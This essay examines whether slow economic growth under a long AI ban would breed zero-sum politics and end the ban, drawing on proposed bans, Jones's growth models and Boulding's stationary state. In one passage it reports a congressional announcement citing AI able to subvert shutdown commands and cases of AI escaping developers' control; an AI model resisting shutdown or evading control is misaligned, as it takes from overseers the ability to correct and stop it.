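# Would slow growth under an AI ban cause political instability and bring the ban down?

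## The argument and the AI bans it concerns

An AI ban is a law or treaty that forbids the development of artificial intelligence beyond some level, usually with no end date. Campaigners, legislators and some of the scientists who founded the field want one because they fear superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all cognitive work. They think nobody knows how to control such a system and that losing control of it could kill everyone. For some years, supporters called for a ban in open letters. Then, in September 2026, members of the United States Congress and the British Parliament introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

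Opponents usually reply that the danger is exaggerated, or that a rival country would ignore the ban and win. Another reply grants the danger and looks at what generations without advanced AI would do to the societies that had agreed to go without it. People who expect AI to speed up economic growth a great deal have the most reason to worry about this, since on their view a ban gives up the most growth. The reply has four premises:

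1. A lasting AI ban means long slow growth.
2. Long slow growth breeds zero-sum politics, conflict and loss of legitimacy.
3. These troubles raise the pressure on states to defect from the ban.
4. The pressure is strong enough to end the ban.

Slow growth here means that output per person rises by less than about 0.5% a year for decades or longer. A country that grew 0.4% a year for sixty years would end up about 27% richer, so people would live much as their grandparents had. At 2% a year, income doubles in 35 years. A recession is a short fall in output, and a country can have one without having slow growth. Politics is zero-sum when one group can gain only what another loses, as when a government with a fixed budget pays for pensions by cutting schools.

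Legitimacy is people's belief that their institutions have a right to rule. People can be unhappy with a government's results and still accept the system, as when voters remove a government over the price of bread and then obey the next one. Defection means breaking or leaving a ban, whether by cheating secretly, withdrawing openly or refusing to enforce it. A government defects if it keeps the ban in law but stops prosecuting companies that break it.

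If all four premises are true, the ban is self-undermining, meaning that its own effects cause its collapse. For example, voters kept poor by a ban might elect a government that repeals it. By contrast, if a ban fails because chips have become so cheap that anyone can train a dangerous model at home, it fails for an outside reason and not because of slow growth.

The argument concludes that a ban would impoverish and embitter the world, which requires only the first two premises, and that the ban would not last, which requires all four. These conclusions are in tension, because a ban that collapses after fifteen years cannot cause a century of stagnation. Both can hold only if the strain builds slowly enough for great harm to come first but still breaks the ban in the end. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together a chance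 of about 24%.

### Who has made parts of the argument

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, stated the worry starkly in *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about an online debate over pausing AI. Giving his own views at the end, he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. But he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that within a hundred years humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela".

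The 50% figure covers much more than slow growth. Alexander thinks the most likely disaster is that people kill themselves off with synthetic biology. Failing that, he expects some mixture of technological and economic stagnation, totalitarianism, illiberalism, mob rule, falling birth rates and genetic decline to make the world poorer and its institutions worse. He does not say how much of the 50% comes from this mixture and how much from engineered plagues. He lists stagnation alongside illiberalism but does not claim that it causes illiberalism. He supports none of this with data, a model or a historical case, so the number is best read as one thoughtful person's hunch. He also does not treat it as a reason to oppose every pause. He thinks this kind of decline would take a few generations to reach a crisis, and that short, well-designed pauses could make AI go better without adding much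 to the risk.

Alexander also doubted that a ban could last so long, for reasons that had little to do with growth. As computers get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, a ban would eventually have to cover ordinary laptops, and people who dislike AI would stop supporting it once it interfered with their own machines. Using a forecasting tool that then predicted transformative AI for 2040, he could push the date back no further than 2070, even assuming drastic restrictions on computing power. This somewhat reassured him about stagnation, since a shorter ban would leave less time for it, but he noted that rules that look temporary or unworkable sometimes last. He guessed that nobody a century ago would have believed that California could more or less stop building houses.

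In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026), the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide public, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence built, counting only their own interests. In his simplest model, they live 40 more years on average without it and about 1,400 with it, if it goes well and cures ageing. Launching at once then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so *x* can be as high as 97%. More elaborate versions, in which safety research lowers the risk over time, often favour a delay, typically of only a few years.

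Bostrom's main objection to a long ban is therefore the deaths that happen while everyone waits. The political worry is one of several he raises about how a pause could backfire, which include a recession and lowered hopes that lead people to see the world as zero-sum. This is close to the step from slow growth to zero-sum politics, but a recession is not slow growth, and a pause that goes wrong within a few years differs from a ban that lasts a century.

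Alexander asserts something close to the claim that slow growth leads to political breakdown, and Bostrom raises it as a possibility, but neither gives evidence for it. The claim could still be true, but support for it has to come from economics and political science, where people have studied the question for reasons unconnected with AI.

The 2023 debate, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, also covered the later steps, the pressure to defect and the end of the ban. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that progress in countries outside a pause limits how long it can last, because political pressure to lift it mounts as those countries catch up. Belrose also expected fierce, possibly violent disputes among the pausing countries over when to end the pause. Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought that an indefinite pause would either collapse or need increasingly draconian international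 pressure to keep it going. In both accounts, the strain comes from rivals and cheaper hardware, so a pausing country with a booming economy would face it too. The four-premise argument therefore adds to theirs only if it can show that stagnation increases pressures that would exist anyway.

### What the proposals would prohibit

How much growth a ban gives up depends on what it forbids, and the proposals differ widely.

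The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 proposes the simplest ban, a prohibition only on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. One signatory, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, counted more than 800 prominent names. Read literally, the Statement would not restrict any weaker system, even one better than today's.

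Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a lower threshold in their bill, which bans superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or which someone could easily modify to that level. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) instead describes the first test as beating human performance in most domains or tasks. The difference matters for growth because a ban that starts at "match" forbids AI that merely equals a competent engineer or accountant and costs less. Economists who expect fast growth expect it to come from this kind of AI.

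The same bill contains a separate pause on "advanced" AI, which covers any system whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations. A regulator can check this limit without judging how capable a model is. But as methods improve, developers get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit allows more and more capable systems unless somebody keeps lowering it.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty based on limits of this kind. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the scale of training, tracked AI chips to verify the cap, and outlawed research leading towards superintelligence. Existing applications would stay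 in use. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Nate Soares, its president, call for one of the strictest bans anyone has proposed. Bostrom summarises their proposal as a global ban on advanced AI, on the computing infrastructure behind it and on research into better algorithms.

The campaign group ControlAI drafted the British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. It defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state: a system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. A highly productive system that could do none of this would be legal under that definition, but the draft's rules on "precursors" limit this freedom.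 They make automated AI research a crime in itself, with a penalty of up to life imprisonment, and require ministers to restrict improvements in skills such as hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Developers cannot plead that they meant to produce "benefits of any kind". However, ministers must keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk, and explain to Parliament why their precautions go no further than the threat requires.

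Most of these proposals amount to a freeze, which stops the development of stronger AI but leaves existing systems in use. A law firm could keep using its current AI, but nobody could train a better one. A rollback would also withdraw existing systems, so the firm would have to stop using its AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim, who argued for regulation in the 2023 debate, was surprised that a fair number of people wanted to go back to before GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year.

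A ban meant to freeze AI progress can also remove AI already in use if its definitions are too broad. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the Sanders bill would do this, since by the sponsors' own account existing AI has the traits they would ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, gives this argument some support. It includes systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those to be banned, and describes recent cases in which AI had escaped its developers' control. The new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. If it decided that a model in daily commercial use met the definition, businesses would lose a tool they already used. Output would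 drop suddenly, which would be closer to a recession than to slow growth, and people might well resent that more than the loss of growth they had never seen.

### How the proposals would end

The argument concerns bans that last for generations, so a proposal's duration matters as much as its breadth. Hardly anyone now proposes a ban with a fixed term. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months on training anything more powerful than GPT-4, but the organisers of that year's debate could not find any participant to defend it.

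Most of the proposed bans would end when a condition is met. The October 2025 Statement, which *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) reproduces, would keep the prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk. The pause in the Sanders bill would end much sooner, once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules, after which companies could build advanced AI under a federal charter. Sanders had taken a similar approach in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the building of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI.

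The other proposals set no end date. The Sanders ban on superintelligence is permanent, and the British draft gives no condition for lifting its ban. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

| Proposal | What it would prohibit | How it would end | Does the argument touch it? |
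|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After six months or more | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | On scientific consensus and public support | If the conditions go unmet for generations |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty, 2025 | Training above a computing limit; research towards superintelligence | When development is safe | Yes, if that takes generations |
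| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty, 2025 | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and its research | Never, on paper | Yes, most fully |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the ban | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks | Never | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill: the pause | Training that takes 10^25 operations or more | When a new department has staff and rules | Only if the pause drags on |
| British bill | AI able to overpower the state; automated AI research | Never | Partly |

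A permanent national ban has no exit written into it, but a later Congress or Parliament can repeal it with a majority. Leaving a treaty is different, because other states may punish a country for it. A temporary ban can also become permanent. Barnett pointed to moratoria that supporters had presented as temporary and that became permanent, including the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, and to regulators so strict that hardly anyone built a nuclear plant for decades. The pause in the Sanders bill could also become permanent if a hostile Congress never funded the new department.

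None of these measures was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the Sanders bill unlikely to pass a Congress under Republican control. More than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, but the British government does not support it, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons, notes that bills of this type very rarely pass. At the United Nations that September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI controls.

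The argument concerns a ban that nobody has yet enacted. It applies most strongly to the broadest version, a worldwide ban that stops AI at or below human level, covers research as well as products, and lasts for generations. It is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone, because improvements in permitted AI could continue to raise output, as could other industries. Even for the broad ban, the argument depends first on how slowly an economy would grow without the banned AI.

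## How slow growth would be under an AI ban

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Over the periods the argument covers, a small change in that rate has a very large effect on income. The table shows the factor by which income grows at different steady rates.

| Growth a year | Over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
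| 2% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 52 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.5% | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.3% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Two centuries at 0.5% produce about as much total growth as one century at 1%. Under the first premise, a world with a lasting ban belongs in the bottom two rows. Whether it does depends on how fast an economy grows when only people do the inventing, not on how much growth the banned AI would have added.

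### Growth when only people invent

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the model that bears most directly on this. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use one spreadsheet program, which somebody had to write only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and the stock grows as fast as researchers can add to it:

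*g* = *R*^λ / *A*^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, *R* is the number of researchers and *A* is that stock, measured by the productivity it makes possible. λ measures how much extra researchers add to progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. At lower values it adds less, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0 they don't get harder to find, and at β = 3 the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research each time productivity doubles.

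Growth can hold steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n* and the bottom at β*g*. Setting these equal gives the long-run growth rate:

*g* = λ*n*/β

A world with ten times as many researchers would be richer, but in the long run it would grow no faster. Only a rising number of researchers keeps growth going, and that number cannot rise faster than the population forever. (Jones also multiplies by a term for how much ideas matter to output, which the estimates below set to 1.)

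*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared American productivity growth with the research behind it. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while productivity growth had stayed level or fallen, so each unit of effort produced about 1/41 as much growth. This average could mislead if inventors keep opening up new fields that are easy at first, so the paper also examined individual fields. Doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Improving crop yields and the treatment of cancer and heart disease also took increasing research effort for the same progress.

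Based on this work, Jones uses a β of about 3 for the whole economy and a λ of 1. With these values, if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, long-run growth is about 0.33% a year, well within the range of slow growth.

The United States reached 2% growth mostly through changes that can happen only once. By Jones's rough accounting for the years since 1950, longer schooling added 0.5 percentage points of the 2%, and a rising share of people in work, mainly women, added 0.2. A growing share of people doing research added 0.7, and better use of talent as discrimination declined added 0.3. Population growth added the remaining 0.3. Schooling cannot keep getting longer forever, and in the United States it has already levelled off at just under 14 years. Growth in research employment has also slowed, from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018.

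The population may also stop growing. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, and *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) reports that the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan. If the population shrinks, fewer researchers each year look for new ideas, which keep getting harder to find. Growth then falls to zero. Jones finds that if the population falls by 1% a year, income levels off at 60% to 90% above today's level.

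Timing matters as much as the final rate, since a ban could end before slow growth arrives. Suppose that ideas now add 1% a year to income, as in Jones's accounting, and that the share of people doing research stops rising today. With λ at 1 and β at 3, his equations give the following:

| Number of researchers | Growth falls below 0.5% after | Income after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | About 70 years | 1.8 times today's |
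| Stays constant | About 33 years | 1.6 times |
| Shrinks 1% a year | About 22 years | 1.4 times |

Even in the worst case, growth takes about two decades to become slow, and with a growing population it takes most of a lifetime.

The table's assumptions about the share of people doing research are probably too pessimistic. When Jones wrote, fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were researchers, and he expects China, India and other countries to supply many more. Tripling the number of researchers would eventually make income 1.44 times as high, and a sevenfold rise would make it 1.91 times as high. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 points a year to growth. Jones also cites an estimate that removing the barriers that keep women out of invention could add up to 0.3 points a year in the United States. The table's rows average about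 0.35% to 0.6% a year over the century. If these gains can simply be added, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. That is much slower than past growth, but most of the range is too fast to count as slow growth in the argument's sense.

The value of β is also uncertain. Studies of migration suggest that larger populations raise productivity by more than Jones assumes. One study, of Germans resettled after the Second World War, would imply long-run growth of about 0.9% a year rather than 0.33%. Jones suspects that such studies overstate the effect, because they count people and firms moving from one region to another. The estimates rest on less than a century of data, and the premise depends on them holding for one or two centuries more.

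In all these calculations, the slowdown comes from schooling, birth rates and the growing difficulty of research. An AI ban would not cause any of it, but might rule out the best way to escape it.

### What the banned AI would add

AI that could do research would make growth depend less on population. In the formula, *n* would become the growth rate of all researchers, including programs running on chips. Chips can be manufactured much faster than people can be raised to become scientists. If the effective research workforce grew by 15% a year, λ*n*/β would be 5%.

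The machines have to multiply that fast, however. In the second version of Jones's model, their number grows only in step with the economy. If machines do a share α of research tasks and people still make all the goods, long-run growth is *n*/(β − α). With β at 3 and *n* at 1%, automating every research task raises growth only from 0.33% to 0.5%. If machines can also replace people in making goods, growth keeps accelerating. More output can then be invested in more machines, which produce more output and more ideas, and in the model income becomes infinite within a finite time. The largest forecasts therefore depend on AI that can replace people almost everywhere, the kind that the broader proposals would forbid.

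Many economists doubt that partial automation would make an economy grow much. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the scarcest ones, which they call weak links, hold back the rest. In a simple case of their formula, ten equally important tasks make up an economy. If machines supplied an unlimited amount of one task, total output would rise by about 11%. If they did so for five tasks, output would double, and for nine it would rise tenfold. The limit on output would disappear only when machines took over the tenth.

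When Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data and assume that AI continues past patterns of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060. They call the paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they describe as heroic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come earlier and forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in their fastest scenario. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the split between the two camps largely to weak links, the tasks that hold up the rest of production. The split can't be settled from history, since no earlier machine could move on to whatever task was the weak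 link.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median member of each group forecast American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with a long-run baseline of 1.7% from official and private forecasters. Under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of about 3.5% by 2050. These figures are for the whole economy, so growth per person would be lower wherever the population is rising. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title (2026), so the answers don't reflect advances made later in 2026.

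Published estimates vary even more. Among those that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the figure at 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives.

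| If this forecast is right | Growth with advanced AI | What a ban gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Hardly above the old trend | Very little |
| Economists in the survey, rapid scenario | About 3.5% by 2050 | About 1.8 points a year against the baseline |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 13% by 2040, later explosive | Almost all future income |

The estimates of growth without AI are the same in every row. Someone who expects an AI explosion has reason to think a ban would give up a lot of growth, but no extra reason to think growth under the ban would be slow. This limits how much the forecasts can support the first premise, which is about how people would live under a ban, not what they would miss.

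### Freezing AI or rolling it back

A freeze would leave the models of late 2026 in use, and businesses have barely begun to adapt to them. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that even powerful technologies can take decades to change a whole economy. An extra 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years would raise output by 5% to 14%. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is based on the tasks that GPT-4 could do in 2023 with additional software. Current models can do much more, so the gains still to come from adopting them should be larger.

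Such gains end once everyone has adopted the technology, unless AI also takes over the search for ideas. The formula implies that if existing models permanently doubled the effective number of researchers, income would end up about 26% higher, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. A tenfold increase in researchers would roughly double income. Either gain would take decades to arrive, and growth would then return to its earlier rate. A freeze would therefore delay slow growth, perhaps by a decade or two, but not prevent it.

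Some freezes would allow faster growth than that. If companies could keep adding copies of the same models, the effective number of researchers could continue to rise even if no model improved. The British bill and the Statement on Superintelligence set no limit on the number of copies, while Sanders's moratorium on new data centres would restrict it sharply for as long as it lasted. Weak links would eventually hold back the extra copies too, because the copies would have to wait for experiments, approvals and decisions that still needed people.

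Jones and Tonetti estimated how fast American productivity would have grown from 1950 to 2023 if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. They found that 87% of the growth would have disappeared. That figure is an upper limit on the share of growth that an AI ban could remove, because it covers automation of every kind, from combine harvesters to software, and a ban would not stop people from inventing a better harvester. A freeze would also let businesses hand more tasks to the AI they have. Still, the estimate suggests that a very broad ban, one that stopped most new automation of mental work, would greatly reduce growth.

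A rollback would take away tools already in use, so it would reduce output more at the start. Researchers would go back to doing by hand what AI had been doing for them. Growth would then continue from a lower level of output, without a decade or two of AI adoption to soften the slowdown.

### A recession at the start

The start of a ban could also bring a recession, because American growth in 2026 depended heavily on AI spending. The government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of AI investment (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). In the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment was growing at 37.4% a year (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI investment added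 about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*). In August, it was estimated to account for about a third of all growth (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth*).

These numbers measure how much rising investment adds to growth. If AI investment stopped rising but didn't fall, growth would drop from 4.3% to about 3% by Slok's figure, which is not a recession. Output would shrink if investment collapsed, as it might if a ban persuaded investors that the data centres under construction would never be profitable. A ban on superintelligence alone might not cause such a collapse, since companies would still want computing power to run existing models.

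Much of the spending on AI also goes abroad. According to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), imports of computers and chips in the third quarter took about as much off growth as investment in computers and software added to it. If companies stopped buying these machines, the countries that make them would bear a large part of the loss. American losses would be heavier in the construction of data centres and power stations.

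The larger danger may come through the stock market. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, thinks that gains on shares have been driving consumer spending and that the economy is vulnerable to a collapse of what he calls the AI bubble. A ban could set off that collapse, though the bubble could also collapse without one. But Baker also says the boom is taking workers and materials from other projects. Spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that data centres have displaced home building. Builders who lost work on data centres could go back to housing, but the move would take time.

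Even a bad recession would be a small loss compared with generations of slow growth. If a recession permanently cut output by 3% and growth then returned to 2% a year, people would be 3% poorer after thirty years than without it. Thirty years of growth at 0.5% instead of 2% would leave them 36% poorer. But the recession would be far easier to notice and to blame on the ban. It would also come when the ban was new, while slow growth might arrive decades later, when people could blame it on many other things.

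### Whether other industries could keep growing

Some people in the debate over pausing AI doubt that stopping one technology would much affect the rest of the economy. Their main example is nuclear power, which many people in the 1970s expected to be the energy source of the future. Regulation then made new American plants so expensive that utilities almost stopped building them, and the first reactor of a new generation came into use only in 2023. Growth was probably a little slower as a result, but other industries went on inventing, and average income roughly doubled between 1978 and 2023. Neither war nor economic collapse followed, though someone told in 1978 that nuclear power would stall might have predicted one. On this view, AI would be one more stifled industry, and people would put their money and talent into others, such as fusion or space travel.

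The comparison with nuclear power is good evidence that a rich society can hold back a promising technology for decades without collapsing. It is weaker evidence about growth, because coal and gas could generate electricity in place of nuclear power. Other technologies that governments or campaigners have held back, such as geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans, have even narrower uses. AI is useful in most kinds of office work and in research, including research on fusion, so a closer parallel would be a ban on semiconductors in 1960. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones groups AI with electricity, semiconductors and the internet as a general purpose technology, and thinks its effects may be broader than theirs because it automates intelligence.

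Weak links support the nuclear comparison, at least for a while. Jones argues in the same paper that growth will accelerate only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them, and he expects modest effects for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). If he is right, the first decades of a freeze would look much like the years after 1978, with AI stalled and other industries carrying on. The two cases would differ later, when unrestricted AI would have replaced the last weak links.

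Moving researchers from AI to other industries could also slow growth. Jones's estimates of β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, run from 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. If AI is more like chips than like corn, a ban would push researchers into fields where progress takes more effort. Nobody has measured whether AI is like chips in this respect.

The economy after 1978 also had advantages that it would lack under a ban starting now. Average years of schooling were still rising, women were still entering paid work, and research employment was growing faster than it does today. All of this helped other industries keep growing while nuclear power stalled. Other industries would probably keep growing under an AI ban too, but more slowly than they did then.

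## Zero-sum politics in an economy that does not grow

The argument's second premise is that long periods of slow growth lead to zero-sum politics. "Zero-sum" can describe a situation in which some people can gain only if others lose. It can also describe a belief that gains for one person or group tend to mean losses for others, whether or not this is true. Two grocers who share a village with a fixed number of customers are in a zero-sum situation, even if they never think about it. A voter in a booming city who is sure that every job a newcomer gets is one fewer for the locals holds a zero-sum belief, which is false if the boom is creating jobs for both. Slow growth could cause conflict by leaving less to share out, or by leading people to resent each other's success.

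### Sharing out an economy of 100

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the poorer half of the population get 20 and the richer half 80. If it grows by 2%, the government can give the extra 2 to the poorer half, raising their income by 10%, while the richer half keep their 80. If it doesn't grow, the government can give the poorer half the same raise only by taking 2 from the richer half, who lose 2.5% of their income.

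Slow growth falls between these two cases:

| Growth a year | What the poorer half can gain in a year at no one's loss | Years until they could double their income this way |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 5% | 18 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 37 |
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 61 |
| 0% | Nothing | Never |

Only the bottom row is strictly zero-sum. Most of the estimates of growth without advanced AI average between about 0.35% and 1.3% a year over a century, so governments under a ban would still have some growth to share out, though much less than they are used to.

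The table also overstates what the poorer half usually gains from growth, because no government hands them all of it. If everyone's income rises in proportion, the poorer half gets 0.4 of the extra 2. But people may feel that they are losing even when their income holds steady. If the richer half expected their usual 2% rise and got nothing, they might fight over it as if somebody had taken it from them.

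### Boulding's stationary state

Kenneth Boulding, an economist at the University of Colorado, described where this could lead in *The Stationary State*, a September 1972 essay in the magazine Resources. He defined a stationary state as an economy in which neither population nor productivity grows, and thought the United States was much closer to one than anybody had imagined ten or twenty years earlier. American birth rates had fallen sharply since 1961. Much of the earlier growth had come from people leaving farms as farming became more productive, but only 6% of workers still worked on farms, so doubling farm productivity again would free only another 3% for other work. In Jones's accounting half a century later, American growth also depended on gains that a country can make only once.

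Boulding argued in Resources that economic growth settles most conflicts, because the poor can get richer without the rich getting poorer. In a stationary state, the poor can gain only what the rich lose, and the rich can gain only by exploiting the poor more. Since the rich may be the most powerful people, they have a strong incentive to do so. Boulding thought that progress had made exploitation obsolete and that the stationary state would bring it back. He warned that the struggle could end in war, revolution and "the decay of all legitimacies".

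The claim about redistribution follows from arithmetic, but the claim about exploitation needs a further argument, because powerful groups have often robbed weak ones in growing economies too. Growth gives powerful groups something to lose. Suppose the richer half could seize 2 a year from the poorer half, but the resulting strife would stop all growth. The richer half's income would rise from 80 to 82 and stay there. If they left the poorer half alone and the economy grew by 2% a year, they would have 81.6 after one year and 83.2 after two, so the seizure would leave them worse off by the second year. At 0.5% growth, that would take until the fifth year. With no growth, the seizure would leave them permanently better off.

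That holds only if the strife does no other damage. If it also destroyed 5% of output, the richer half would end up with about 78, less than they started with. Factories, banks and software companies stop working when the people in them stop cooperating, so taking by force probably causes large losses in a modern economy even when it isn't growing. The powerful would gain most from exploitation where they can take things with little loss, such as land, mines or the government's own budget.

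Boulding's short essay relies on reasoning and offers no evidence that legitimacy decays in a stationary state. He left the outcome open because he thought it depended heavily on people's ability to invent new social arrangements. One such arrangement was greater equality, which he defended as a way to keep the peace, not as a matter of justice. He accepted that deserving people would get less than they deserved. He also thought a happier outcome was possible, in which humanity has matured and can put its energy into knowledge, art and love. Herman Daly, the best-known advocate of a planned steady state, granted the central point. Grist's *means of distribution* quotes him as saying that without growth a society can no longer avoid the question of relative shares.

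Boulding could think of only three developments that might drastically change this picture: artificial life, artificial intelligence and a shield against gravity. He thought none of them probable within 50 or 100 years, except possibly artificial life, but artificial intelligence arrived after about 50. An AI ban would therefore block one of the few ways out he could see. He imagined a stationary state from which there seemed to be no escape, whereas people living under a ban would know that a law was blocking the way out, and they could blame that law and try to repeal it.

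The U.S. economy has grown over the half-century since 1972, so that period is not a test of his prediction. The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman later made the related claim that rising living standards make societies more tolerant, and he had much more historical evidence for it.

### Jobs and competition without growth

Zero growth could also cause unemployment. If productivity grew by 3% a year while output stayed fixed, firms would need about 3% fewer workers each year. If the labour force also grew by 2% a year, unemployment would rise by about 5 percentage points a year. Starting from full employment, more than a fifth of the workforce would be out of work within five years. Competition for jobs would then be zero-sum, since anyone who found a job would be keeping somebody else out of it.

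This arithmetic applies to a society that caps its output while its technology keeps improving, as might happen under a strict environmental limit on production. An AI ban would cap a technology but not output. If the ban held productivity growth down to 0.3% a year and the labour force stayed the same size, unemployment would rise by only about 0.3 points a year even if output didn't grow at all. If the labour force shrank by 1% a year, as it might with today's birth rates, firms would run short of workers. A ban would also protect some jobs that stronger AI would have taken over. Mass unemployment is therefore a weak reason to fear slow growth under an AI ban, although a recession at the start of the ban could still put many people out of work for a time.

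A society without growth might become more competitive or less. If people can get ahead only by overtaking someone else, the ambitious may compete harder. But if the rewards stop growing, many people may decide they aren't worth the effort. The argument against a ban assumes the first outcome, because people who have stopped competing are unlikely to start a civil war over their share of the economy.

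### Whether people can still gain from trade

People still gain from trade in an economy that does not grow. When a baker sells a loaf, the baker would rather have the money and the customer would rather have the bread, so both gain. An economy that produces the same amount every year does so through a vast number of such exchanges. Only changes in how that output is divided are zero-sum, because the total does not rise and one person can get more only if others get less.

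A worker's pay can rise with experience for forty years even if average pay stays level, because the best-paid older workers retire and young people start at the bottom. Most people in an economy that does not grow could therefore still be promoted, move to a better house and retire comfortably.

This is a good reply to the idea that a society without growth becomes a war of all against all, because the combatants would destroy the exchanges they live on. It is a weaker reply to the worry about politics, because governments spend much of their time deciding how to divide income. Suppose pensions take 10 of an economy of 100, and the number of pensioners rises by half over twenty years. Keeping each pensioner's income the same then takes 15. With no growth, everyone else's share falls from 90 to 85, and they will have to vote for that or refuse it. With growth of 0.5% a year, the economy reaches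 about 110 and everyone else has about 95, so even slow growth would make a large difference to an ageing society.

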